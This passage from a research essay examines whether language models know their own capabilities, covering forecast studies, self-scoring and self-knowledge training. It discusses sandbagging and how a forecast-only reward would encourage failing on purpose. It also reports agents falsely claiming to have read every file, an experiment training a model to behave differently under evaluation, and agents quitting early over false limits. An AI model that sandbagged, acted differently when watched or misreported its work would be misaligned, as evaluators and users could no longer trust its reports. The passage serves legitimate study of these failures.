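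The missing experiment on unrequested roles would not be hard to run. Researchers could take long coding sessions and, in one set, add a few remarks to the model's earlier messages in which it mentions a long day or says that it is slow at this kind of work. In a second set, they would add remarks of the same length about something irrelevant, and they would leave a third set unchanged. No instruction would mention a role. If the agents solved fewer problems after the remarks about fatigue or slowness than after the irrelevant ones, and recovered when the researchers removed them, then remarks about a human limit the model does not have would have lowered its performance.

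## Asking models to predict whether they will succeed

Nobody has tested whether a remark about tiredness makes an agent work worse, but researchers have studied another kind of capability self-report in detail. They ask a model how likely it is to succeed at a task, then have it try. The forecasts are nearly always too high, whereas a model that was generally modest about itself would underestimate its chances.

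The main study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), has three experiments on programming tasks and uses two measures that are easy to confuse.

### Overconfidence and discrimination

Overconfidence is the average probability a model states, minus the share of tasks it solves:

overconfidence = mean stated probability − success rate

Discrimination, which papers usually call AUROC, is the chance that the model gave a higher forecast to a randomly chosen task it solved than to a randomly chosen task it failed, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means that every solved task ranked above every failed one, and guessing would produce 0.5.

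Suppose two models each attempt the same ten tasks and solve the same four.

| Task | Model A's forecast | Model B's forecast | Result for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 40% | Solved |
| 2 | 92% | 40% | Solved |
| 3 | 90% | 40% | Failed |
| 4 | 85% | 40% | Solved |
| 5 | 80% | 40% | Failed |
| 6 | 78% | 40% | Solved |
| 7 | 75% | 40% | Failed |
| 8 | 70% | 40% | Failed |
| 9 | 65% | 40% | Failed |
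| 10 | 60% | 40% | Failed |

Model A's forecasts average 79% and its success rate is 40%, so it is overconfident by 39 percentage points. But it ranks the tasks well. Pairing each of the four solved tasks with each of the six failed ones gives 24 pairs. Tasks 1 and 2 each rank above all six failures, task 4 above five, and task 6 above four, so 21 pairs are in the right order and the discrimination is 21/24, or about 0.88.

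Model B has no overconfidence, but it gives both tasks in every pair the same probability of success, so its discrimination is 0.5. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a forecaster that always predicts the true overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which tasks will succeed.

Model A's fault is much easier to fix than Model B's. Anyone who knows Model A's record can remove its overconfidence by subtracting 39 points from each forecast, without changing the ranking, but no such correction would help Model B.

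### Forecasts before a single task

In the first experiment, Barkan and colleagues used 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. They showed a model each task and asked for the probability that it would succeed in one attempt, warning in the prompt that a later failure would be "a very costly mistake". The model then attempted the task in a separate conversation. The models came from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Barkan and colleagues turned off hidden reasoning because a model might otherwise solve the task first and report the outcome.

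Every model was overconfident, despite the warning. Most discriminated better than chance. Within the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and tended to discriminate better, though most of them still discriminated worse than several Llama and GPT models. The other two families showed no such trend.

It is odd that models that are better at programming are no better at predicting whether they will succeed at it. One explanation is that they base their predictions on how hard a task looks for AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar found something similar for behavioural tendencies, where leading models' predictions fitted smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

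Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models for the same kind of forecast on tasks that an agent carries out through a command line. All three were overconfident on both benchmarks. GLM-5.2, a large open model, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41 points. On one task, both models forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B never did. On another task, however, GLM-5.2 forecast 96% and Qwen3.5-9B forecast 18%, and both were about right.

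### Contracts that cost money to fail

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered a model nine programming contracts, one after another. For each contract, the model gave its estimated chance of success and accepted or declined. It earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for a wrong one. After each accepted contract, the model received the result, and the whole history stayed in its context window.

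To build the contracts, the researchers took 271 tasks that all the tested models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They used every possible sequence of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks (2⁹ = 512), and adjusted the set slightly for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Half of the contracts were therefore solvable. A model that accepted every contract, or declined every one, would break even on average. A model that predicted its success perfectly would earn an average of 50 cents per contract.

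GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour over the nine contracts, and its average profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn substantially more. General ability did not reliably predict how well a model did, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

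Sonnet 3.5 earned more because it became more selective, not because it got better at telling good contracts from bad ones. Its ranking was already somewhat better than chance, so turning down the contracts it rated lowest removed more failures than successes. All the models remained overconfident to the end, with average forecasts above 50%.

It is unclear how much of the improvement came from learning from experience. The system prompt told the model that accepting a contract and failing "indicates that you were overconfident", and that it should be more judicious afterwards, so some models may just have followed this advice better than others. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adds to the doubt, because it found that models could accurately report performance figures they were given but struggled to form a trustworthy view of their own ability from experience.

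The choice of tasks also makes this a weak test of self-knowledge. Every model had solved the solvable tasks and failed the others, so a model could predict its own success very well by recognising what is hard for any language model.

### Sensible decisions from wrong estimates

When success earns $1 and failure costs $1, a contract with success probability *p* is worth 2*p* − 1 dollars on average. A model that maximizes average profit should therefore accept whenever *p* is above 50%. Model A in the table forecasts at least 60% for every task, so it would accept all ten and lose $2. If 39 percentage points were subtracted from each forecast, the same rule would lead it to accept only tasks 1 to 3 and earn $1.

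Barkan and colleagues concluded that real models also made roughly rational decisions based on estimates that were too high. They grouped each model's decisions by how much money it had at the time, then found the cut-off that best separated the contracts it accepted from those it declined. Nearly all decisions fell on the expected side.

The cut-offs also show how much each model disliked losing money. At its cut-off *p*, a model with *w* dollars should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

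*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

Here *u* is the value the model places on having a given amount. We can set *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1. If a model with no money accepts a contract only when it puts its chance of success above 70%, then 0.7 + 0.3 · *u*(−1) = 0, so *u*(−1) is about −2.3. Losing a dollar therefore matters to it more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk, which explains how Sonnet 3.5 could turn down half of the contracts while its forecasts stayed too high.

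The phrase "roughly rational" slightly overstates what the test can show. Barkan and colleagues cite the rise in every model's *u* with money as evidence, but the equation guarantees this rise for any cut-offs between 0 and 100%. The real evidence is how closely decisions followed the cut-offs. Even that match is partly guaranteed, because the researchers fitted the cut-offs to the same decisions, and a model that accepts nearly everything will match some cut-off whatever its forecasts are. The model also wrote its forecast and decision on the same line, so it may have chosen the decision to match the forecast it had just written.

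Still, an agent that chooses its own work will probably act on its estimates, and bad estimates will probably lead it to take on work it should refuse. How much this matters depends on the stakes. If success earns *r* and failure costs *c*, a task is worth attempting when its chance of success is above *c*/(*r* + *c*). For a harmless experiment that takes a minute, almost any chance is good enough. If failure costs nine times what success earns, the chance must be above 90%. On a $1 job with those stakes, an agent that puts its chance at 95% when it is really 60% would expect to gain $0.50 but would lose $3 on average.

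An agent that acts on its estimates could also turn down good work because of a limit it does not have. The studies of time estimates did not test whether this happens. The contracts make it more plausible, although agents might pay less attention to an estimate they had not just written down.

Some agents can either try a task or pass it to a stronger model. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) report in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* that models tend to keep tasks they can't solve, though training improves their choices.

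Overconfidence would also make precise sandbagging difficult. Suppose a model wants to get 50 of 100 test questions right and thinks it has a 90% chance on each, when its real chance is 60%. It would try to answer about 56 questions correctly, deliberately fail the rest, and get only about 34 right. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their target by enough for evaluators to notice.

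### Forecasts during a long task

An agent's forecast might improve once it has seen the code, since it has little to go on before starting. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave models 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a reported fault in real software. The agent could make up to 70 tool calls. After each one, it learned how many it had used and estimated its chance of success again. The experiment compared ten setups, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, and this time some of the models could reason first.

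Seeing more of the task did not help most of the models. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten models, became substantially less so. The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail, because they quickly grew confident about the ones they went on to solve. This ability then fell below its starting level as they slowly grew confident about the tasks they would fail too. Models that reasoned first did no better than models that didn't.

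*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence moved in the opposite direction. The study used 100 harder software tasks, each taking up to about 15 minutes, and had a second agent running on the same model estimate the first agent's chance of success. The second agent could read files but not run anything. The table shows its average forecast at each stage.

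| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before work began | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work was finished | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Opus 4.5 was pessimistic three-quarters of the way through, but once the work was complete, its estimate was more than twice the true success rate. All three models lost about as much confidence on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed, because half-finished code looks broken either way. Their pessimism was therefore little help in predicting the outcome. All three were also slightly better at telling successes from failures before starting than when reviewing the finished work, which may be because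 a finished patch looks plausible even when it is wrong. With only 100 tasks, that difference could be chance.

Differences between the experiments could explain why confidence rose in one and fell in the other. Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked an outside reader and told it to consider whether the agent seemed confused.

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. GPT-5.2 Codex's forecasts dropped by the same amount for patches that worked and patches that failed. Opus 4.5's forecasts dropped by 16 points for patches that failed and 8 points for patches that worked, which suggests it found some real faults, but the sample is too small to be sure.

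### Open problems in mathematics

More recent models can attempt unsolved problems, and they are overconfident about these too. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). The model gave a probability for each and then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 conjectures, mostly because someone had already settled them or their statements were faulty.

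Sol Ultra settled nine of the remaining 87 problems with computer-checked proofs, which is impressive, but its forecasts implied about 54. It was overconfident by 51 points, with an average forecast of 61.7% and a success rate of 10.3%, and it would have been more accurate if it had forecast 50% for every problem.

The design probably accounts for part of this gap. Even a forecaster whose errors went equally in both directions would look overconfident about the problems it picked as most solvable, because it is more likely to pick problems it overrates. Khaitan and colleagues also mention that the model sometimes mistook a promising first step for a complete proof.

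The ranking was still useful, with a discrimination of 0.71. The model solved four (24%) of the 17 problems with forecasts of at least 75%, and five (7%) of the other 70. A mathematician with limited computing time would be better off starting with the highest-ranked problems, but shouldn't expect the model to solve most of them.

### Scores for finished work

*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports an apparent exception. The researchers had agents score their own finished work from 0 to 100 on ProgramBench, where hidden tests measure how much of the rebuilt program works. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated their work by about 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its work by 7 points, but Claude Opus 5 underrated its work by 11 to 15 points.

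| Model | When it gave the score | Actual score | Error | Implied self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | At the end of the task | 60.5% | about +20 | about 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | At the end of the task | 65.1% | about +20 | about 85% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | In a separate turn | 82.0% | +7 | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5 | In a separate turn | 96.8% | −11 to −15 | 82–86% |

The last column assumes that "20%" means 20 percentage points.

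The older and newer models were asked to assess themselves in different ways. For the two older models, the original task included an instruction to print a score "estimated from your own sense of effort" before they stopped. The newer models were asked "How well did you do?" in a new message after they finished. A person asked that after handing in work may suspect that something is wrong with it, and a model could respond in the same way. The older wording is also ambiguous, because a score based on effort might reflect how hard the model tried rather than how well it did.

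The bug-finding reviews showed that wording can change such estimates by 15 points. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) also found, across 12 models and 38 tasks, that models were less overoptimistic when asked about effort than when asked about confidence. If that carried over to ProgramBench, the older wording should have produced lower scores, but it produced higher ones. But Sol also received the new question and still overrated itself, so a separate turn can't be enough to stop a model from doing so.

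The table suggests a simpler explanation. The actual scores range from about 60% to 97%, while the implied self-scores all lie between about 80% and 90%. A model that always rates itself at about 85% will seem overconfident when it does badly and underconfident when it does well. Opus 5 also had almost no room to overrate itself, since its score of 96.8% was only 3.2 points below the maximum average self-score.

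*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this pattern more generally. Models' confidence changes less than their accuracy does as tasks get harder, so they are most overconfident on hard tasks. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have long documented it in people.

Individual runs fit this explanation. Opus 5 predicted 86% for two runs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. When it and Sol tried to rebuild PHP, a large programming language, both recognised that the work had gone badly but still predicted around 70%. They scored 7% and 14.5%. A model that generally underestimated its scores would not have overrated its worst work by more than 50 points.

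So the wording may have lowered Opus 5's scores somewhat, but it probably isn't the main reason for the reversal. Researchers could test this by asking Opus 5 both questions, each at the end of the task and in a separate turn, on programs it rebuilds well and programs it rebuilds badly.

### Overrating success while overstating limits

GPT-5.5 made both kinds of error in the same ProgramBench runs, expecting to need about four times as long as it took and then overrating the result by about 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which cut work short because it underestimated how much room it had left, was also among the Sonnet models that grew more overconfident during Barkan and colleagues' software tasks. The two Sonnet 4.5 findings come from different harnesses, but a generally modest model should not have grown more overconfident in either.

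A claim to a human limit is therefore poor evidence that a model underrates itself. A model might overrate its chance of success and also overstate the time it needs, without being modest or boastful overall, because it has learned to write like a competent professional who would say, "I can do that, but it will take me two weeks." This is only a conjecture, and post-training could also produce the overconfidence on its own. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* notes that if people prefer confident answers, training on their preferences may teach a model to sound surer than it should.

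An agent may also do less than it could and then claim to have done more than it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on reviewing collections of files that would fit in their context windows. A file counted as read if the agent saw just one distinctive line of it, yet agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted faults about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file.

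Opus 5, which gave itself low scores, falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of 100 runs. In its own tests of Opus 5, Anthropic also found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

The Anthropic engineer who built context resets for Sonnet 4.5 also found that agents overrated their own work, confidently praising it even when it was plainly mediocre. As a tester, Claude would find a real bug, decide it was minor and approve the work anyway. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluating agent sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own output.

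Telling an agent in general terms to be bolder is therefore a risky way to correct false limits. It might stop the agent from quitting early, but it might also lead it to accept more contracts it can't fulfil and claim to have read more files it never opened. Telling the agent how much context it has left, or how long similar jobs have taken, corrects the false limit without encouraging it to overrate its work.

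## Training and checking a model's description of itself

Telling an agent how much context it has left corrects one false belief about its limits in one harness. A developer might prefer a model that describes itself correctly from the start, and can try training it on a written description of what it is or rewarding it for correctly predicting its own results.

Written statements can teach a model facts the developer already knows, such as that the model doesn't need sleep. Nobody can write down in advance which of a million programming problems a model will solve, so the model has to learn that by predicting its own results and having those predictions scored.

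### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It describes Claude as "a genuinely novel kind of entity", distinct from science fiction robots, digital humans and simple chat assistants. Anthropic asks Claude to work out what memory, continuity and experience mean for something like itself, "rather than assuming its own experiences must mirror what a human would feel". Some human concepts may apply to Claude in a modified form or not at all.

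Anthropic also names concrete differences between Claude and humans, such as that Claude can lack persistent memory and can run as many instances at once. The company warns that Claude might choose badly if it carried over "humanlike anxieties about self-continuity or failure" without checking whether they fit its situation. An agent that rushes its work because it thinks it is running out of room in its context window comes close to fitting this description.

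These passages give Claude a reason to doubt answers about itself that would be true of a human, but they rarely supply the correct answers. The constitution's section on Claude's nature contains no working times or success rates, so a model that has learned to doubt its estimate of two weeks for a job still doesn't know that the job will take 20 minutes.

OpenAI has treated self-description more as a matter of what the assistant may disclose. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, the assistant can usually tell users about its identity, abilities, knowledge cutoff and tools, even when the developer's instructions are private. But some of the sample replies present a rule as an inability. In one example, a developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The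 recommended reply begins, "I can't answer in miles". Another sample reply is more accurate. When asked about refunds, the assistant replies that it is "not authorized" to give them.

OpenAI has since added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to this guidance, in the update of August 18, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes one of them, honesty and transparency, as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character, and thinks the two now differ more than they did before.

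For false limits, this difference probably matters less than what information the model has. A rule about honesty could have stopped o3 from claiming to run code on a laptop, because o3 had no tool for running code and could have noticed that. The same rule would not help a model that sincerely expects a job to take two weeks. The documents also don't show that models now describe themselves better. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec is a target for behaviour that the models don't yet meet perfectly, and Anthropic expects Claude to fall short of the constitution in some ways.

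### How a statement about a model changes what it does

Training a model on sentences about itself can change its behaviour as well as its answers to questions about itself. In *Taken Out of Context* (2023), Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of several invented chatbots, including Pangolin, an AI that answers in German. The training text included no example of a German reply. The model wrote in German as Pangolin only when the researchers had rephrased each description many times, and larger models did better.

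Marks and colleagues describe a later experiment by Hua and others with a real model, Llama Nemotron. The researchers trained it on documents stating that Llama Nemotron adds type hints (notes on what kind of data each part of a program expects) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when the prompt stated that it was under evaluation, or when it could infer this. The persona selection model predicts this result because a plain statement about the Assistant is evidence about it, as are the replies a developer rewards.

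In both experiments, the statements created a habit that the model didn't have before. This is useful if a developer writes that the model works steadily to the end of a long job, but a false statement that the model tires after an hour might become true in the same way. Complaints about Claude stopping early are now widespread online, so later models may be learning the habit from them. This is a guess, but a developer could test it by training two copies of a small model, one with those complaints in its data and one without.

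A statement is much less likely to create a skill. Berglund and colleagues' models could answer in German because they already knew some German. A document stating that a model is excellent at optimising chip code won't teach it to do this, and may make it overconfident. Written statements are therefore safer for correcting a model's claims to limits it doesn't have than for telling it how good it is.

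Planning is also very different from writing type hints. Both experiments taught a simple habit that a model can perform on cue, so they don't show whether an agent would choose a more ambitious plan after training on documents that state how fast it works.

### Why written descriptions go out of date

A developer has to write the training documents before training ends, so any performance figures in them come from an earlier model or from a guess. Even a correct description can become false when the product around the model changes. OpenAI recorded several such changes in the first half of 2026. In January, it lowered the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally lowered a third, which it restored on February 4. On May 28, it removed canvas, a workspace for editing text and code, from GPT-5.5 Instant. If a model had learned in training how long it thinks or that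 it can open a canvas, its description of itself would have become wrong when the product changed.

Instructions also go out of date. In its August update to the Model Spec, OpenAI removed guidance written for models that didn't reason before answering. Old statements, such as the disclaimers of earlier chatbots, stay on the internet even after the developer has corrected them.

It makes sense to put only lasting facts in the training documents. A model can learn that a pause doesn't restore it, that it can still reread earlier text in its context window, and that a long answer uses tokens but doesn't use up its patience. Facts that change, such as the available tools, the current time and how long similar jobs have taken, belong in the context window, where the harness can update them. The model also has to learn to trust that information over anything it remembers about itself.

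### Rewarding a model for knowing what it can solve

The most thorough test of the other remedy is the June 2026 study by Yang and colleagues. Before attempting each question, a model had to choose whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. Prompting alone didn't get models to judge this reliably, so the researchers trained them to do it.

The researchers first had each model attempt every question five times. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one of the five answers was right. Multiple-choice science questions required at least three right answers, because they are easier to guess. The six models had between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

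The researchers then compared two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy the correct choices and, in some versions, a written reason as well. In reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own short reason and made a choice, and it received a reward of +1 for a correct choice and −1 for an incorrect one.

They scored the choices with a measure called macro F1. For each of the two options, let *P* be the share of the model's picks that were right and *R* the share of the cases calling for that option that the model found. Then

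F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

and macro F1 is the average over the two options. This stops a model from scoring well by always choosing the more common one. Before training, for example, Qwen3-1.7B chose to solve all 722 problems in a set of programming tasks, and its success rate was about 56%. For "solve", *P* was therefore about 0.56 and *R* was 1, which gives an F1 of 0.72. It never chose to hand a problem over, so the F1 for that option was 0 and its macro F1 was 0.36.

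The table shows the scores before and after reinforcement learning, and how much of its original maths performance each model kept.

| Model | Macro F1, maths | Macro F1, science | Maths performance kept after reinforcement learning | Maths performance kept after copying bare labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.53 → 0.80 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 98.8% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.51 → 0.80 | 0.42 → 0.64 | 100.7% | 13.3% |
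| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.77 | 0.45 → 0.62 | 101.4% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.51 → 0.75 | 0.45 → 0.57 | 100.9% | 84.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 0.74 → 0.89 | 0.55 → 0.69 | 101.9% | 2.1% |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.67 → 0.89 | 0.54 → 0.66 | 100.8% | 3.0% |

Reinforcement learning improved every model's choices and left its ability intact. An unchanged average could hide losses on some questions and gains on others, so Yang and colleagues also compared results question by question. After training, 4.5% of questions had switched between solvable and unsolvable, less than the roughly 5.4% they would have expected from retesting an unchanged model.

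Training the models to copy labels alone severely damaged four of the six, perhaps because they learned to reply with a label whatever the question was. Adding written reasons to the labels prevented most of the damage.

### How much of this is self-knowledge?

The maths questions came from three sources, ranging from school exercises to a competition for strong students. A model could make good choices by learning that the competition problems are too hard for it, without judging individual questions. To test this, Yang and colleagues shuffled each model's choices among the questions from the same source. Scores fell by 3.4 to 9.6 points. For five of the six models, the drop was less than half the gain from training, so much of the improvement could have come from recognising the type of question. The drop also suggests that the models did learn something about individual problems.

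The skill also carried over to new material. Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.79 on maths after training only on science, almost as high as after training on maths. Transfer from maths to science was weaker for Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.51 on science after training on maths, compared with 0.64 after training on science. On a new set of maths problems graded by difficulty, Qwen3-4B chose to solve 90.7% of the easiest and 5.8% of the hardest.

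On the programming tasks, which none of the training covered, the best macro F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.41 to 0.63 for Qwen3-4B. The better-scoring version of Qwen3-1.7B had become more selective but was still overconfident, choosing to solve 83% of the problems when its success rate was 58%.

A model might also have learned which problems are hard for language models in general. To check this, the researchers had an unrelated model, OLMoE, attempt each programming problem 32 times. The trained models' choices followed their own success rates more closely than they followed OLMoE's. Handing over the problems that OLMoE failed most often also gave a macro F1 0.05 to 0.06 lower than the trained models' choices did, although those models had seen only the text of each problem.

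This is better evidence of self-knowledge than Barkan and colleagues' contracts could give, where the same tasks were solvable for every model. But a more closely related model would have been a harder test than OLMoE. The share of problems a Qwen model chose to solve differed from the share it could solve by 4.9 percentage points on average. When the researchers paired one Qwen model's choices with another's abilities, the average difference rose only to 7.2 points.

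The reward penalizes handing over a solvable problem as much as keeping an impossible one. In principle, the same training could therefore correct a model that wrongly thinks it can't do something. The study can't show that it does, because these models mostly made the opposite mistake.

### Why the Brier score rewards an honest probability

A reward of +1 or −1 trains a model only to judge whether it is more likely to succeed than fail. It doesn't train the model to distinguish a 55% chance of success from a 95% chance, because "solve" is the best choice in both cases. A user with a risky job needs to know the actual probability.

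The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *q* and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. If the true chance of success is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model can't change the second term on the right by stating a different number. The first term is never negative, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so stating the true probability always gives the best expected score.

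Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving a task. The table compares the Brier score with a simpler penalty, the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome.

| Stated probability | Brier score if it succeeds | Brier score if it fails | Expected Brier score | Expected plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | **0.24** | 0.48 |
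| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | **0.40** |

If a model has a 60% chance of succeeding at a task, its best forecast under the Brier score is 60%. Forecasts of 30% and 90% are equally bad, so the model gains nothing by understating or overstating its chances. Penalizing the plain distance between forecast and outcome would instead teach the model to claim certainty whenever its chances were better than even.

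However, rewarding only the accuracy of the forecast would train a model to sandbag. A model that states a 0% chance of success and then fails on purpose gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while an honest model that tries its best has an expected score of 0.24.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2026) trains models on a reward that avoids this. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. If a model honestly states its probability *p* of being correct, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². A model with a 60% chance of being correct can therefore expect 0.36, while failing on purpose earns 0. Because the expected reward rises with *p*, the model always does better by improving its work. Damani and colleagues found that this training made stated confidence much more accurate without lowering accuracy on the tasks. However, their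 models stated their confidence after answering, which is easier than predicting success in advance.

This remedy only works for claims that can be checked against an outcome, such as "I can solve this" or "this will take two weeks", although a duration needs a different scoring formula. The developer can score "I am tired" only if someone first turns it into a prediction, for example that the model will solve fewer of the next 20 problems than a fresh copy would.

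### Checking a claim

Suppose a coding agent keeps telling users that restructuring their program would take several days and offers a quick patch instead. A researcher wants to know whether the estimate is false and whether it affects the agent's choice to offer the patch.

The researcher should first measure the ability without asking the agent about it. The agent gets 20 restructuring jobs in fresh sessions, with no mention of how long they should take, and the harness times them and runs the tests. The sessions should be fresh because an agent that has just written that a job is too big may act as if it were. If 17 of the 20 jobs pass and the typical one takes 25 minutes, the claim is false for this harness. If most of them fail, the agent may be right to avoid the work even though it gives the wrong reason. The researcher should measure the ability again after any further training. Yang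 and colleagues retested every model because the training could have changed the ability that the model was supposed to predict.

The researcher should also word the question in several ways, asking how long "you" would need, how long a skilled programmer would need, and how long the task would take, with no worker named. The MATS researchers found that swapping one phrase for a synonym barely changed time estimates, while naming a different worker changed them several-fold. If a model's estimate jumps from days to minutes when only a synonym changes, it doesn't reflect a stable belief, and the researcher can't learn much from a single answer.

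To find out whether the claim causes the behaviour, the researcher has to change only the belief, roughly as Cognition did when it gave Sonnet 4.5 a nominally larger context window. Here, a third of the sessions could include a note that similar jobs have taken agents 15 to 40 minutes, another third a note that they have taken two to four days, and the rest a note of the same length about something irrelevant. If the agent restructures more often after the first note and less often after the second, its estimate affects its plan. The agent might take the note as a hint about what the user wants, but this is less likely if the figures are in a log file that it reads anyway.

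Finally, the researcher can ask a different model to predict the agent's results from the same information. If that model predicts them as well as the agent does, the agent's statement contains nothing that general knowledge about AI agents couldn't supply. The agent must predict more accurately than the other model to show that it has special knowledge of itself, though a user who only wants a good forecast can use whichever prediction is more accurate.

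### Can a model observe itself?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than a second model can. They asked about the first model's behaviour in hypothetical situations, such as what the second character of its reply to a certain prompt would be. They fine-tuned the first model to predict itself and the second to predict the first, using records of the first model's actual behaviour. Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly about 48% of the time, compared with about 32% for GPT-4o predicting Llama. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself moved towards the new behaviour.

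The advantage disappeared on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a long piece of writing. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts features of its own reply by partly working out the reply first. This would explain the failure, and it suggests that the method can't help much with time estimates. A model can work out the start of a short reply before it answers, but it can't work through an hour of coding and testing before estimating how long that will take.

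*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025, Anthropic) tested something closer to noticing an inner state. Lindsey recorded the pattern of internal activity associated with a concept, added it to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which performed best, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the pattern was added at the most effective strength and place in the network. They almost never reported an injected thought when there was none.

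In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually called it an accident. If he had injected the matching concept beforehand, Claude was more likely to accept the word as its own and give a reason for it. This suggests that Claude's answer depended partly on its earlier internal activity as well as on the text.

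If a model detects 20% of injections with few false alarms, its positive reports are much more reliable than its silence. When half of the trials contain an injection and the false alarm rate is 1%, about 95% of positive reports will be correct, but about 45% of the trials without a positive report will still contain an injection.

Lindsey's result doesn't make everyday statements like "I am tired" any more believable. A model can produce such statements from human text without any unusual internal state, so their false alarm rate could be very high.

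Later work has mostly weakened the case for introspection. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, found about the same 20% success rate in Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model than Opus 4.1. Its performance collapsed when they changed the task slightly, such as by asking it to pick the injected concept from a list. The model was better at judging the strength of an injection, with up to 70% accuracy where guessing would give 25%. So it may be able to detect a disturbance in its activity but be poor at identifying the injected concept.

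Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) make a more basic criticism in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked 21 open models which sentences were grammatical and compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. If a model could observe its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a very similar model, but the study found no such advantage. Blandfort and Pawar likewise found that models predicted themselves no better than other models predicted them.

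The results don't directly contradict each other, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves, while Song and colleagues and Blandfort and Pawar tested models without such training. Models may have some access to their own processing but not use it unless training rewards them for it. That would also fit the gains Yang and colleagues got from reinforcement learning, though a model could achieve much of that gain by learning from its record of successes and failures, without observing its own processing.

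### Does this only hide the symptom?

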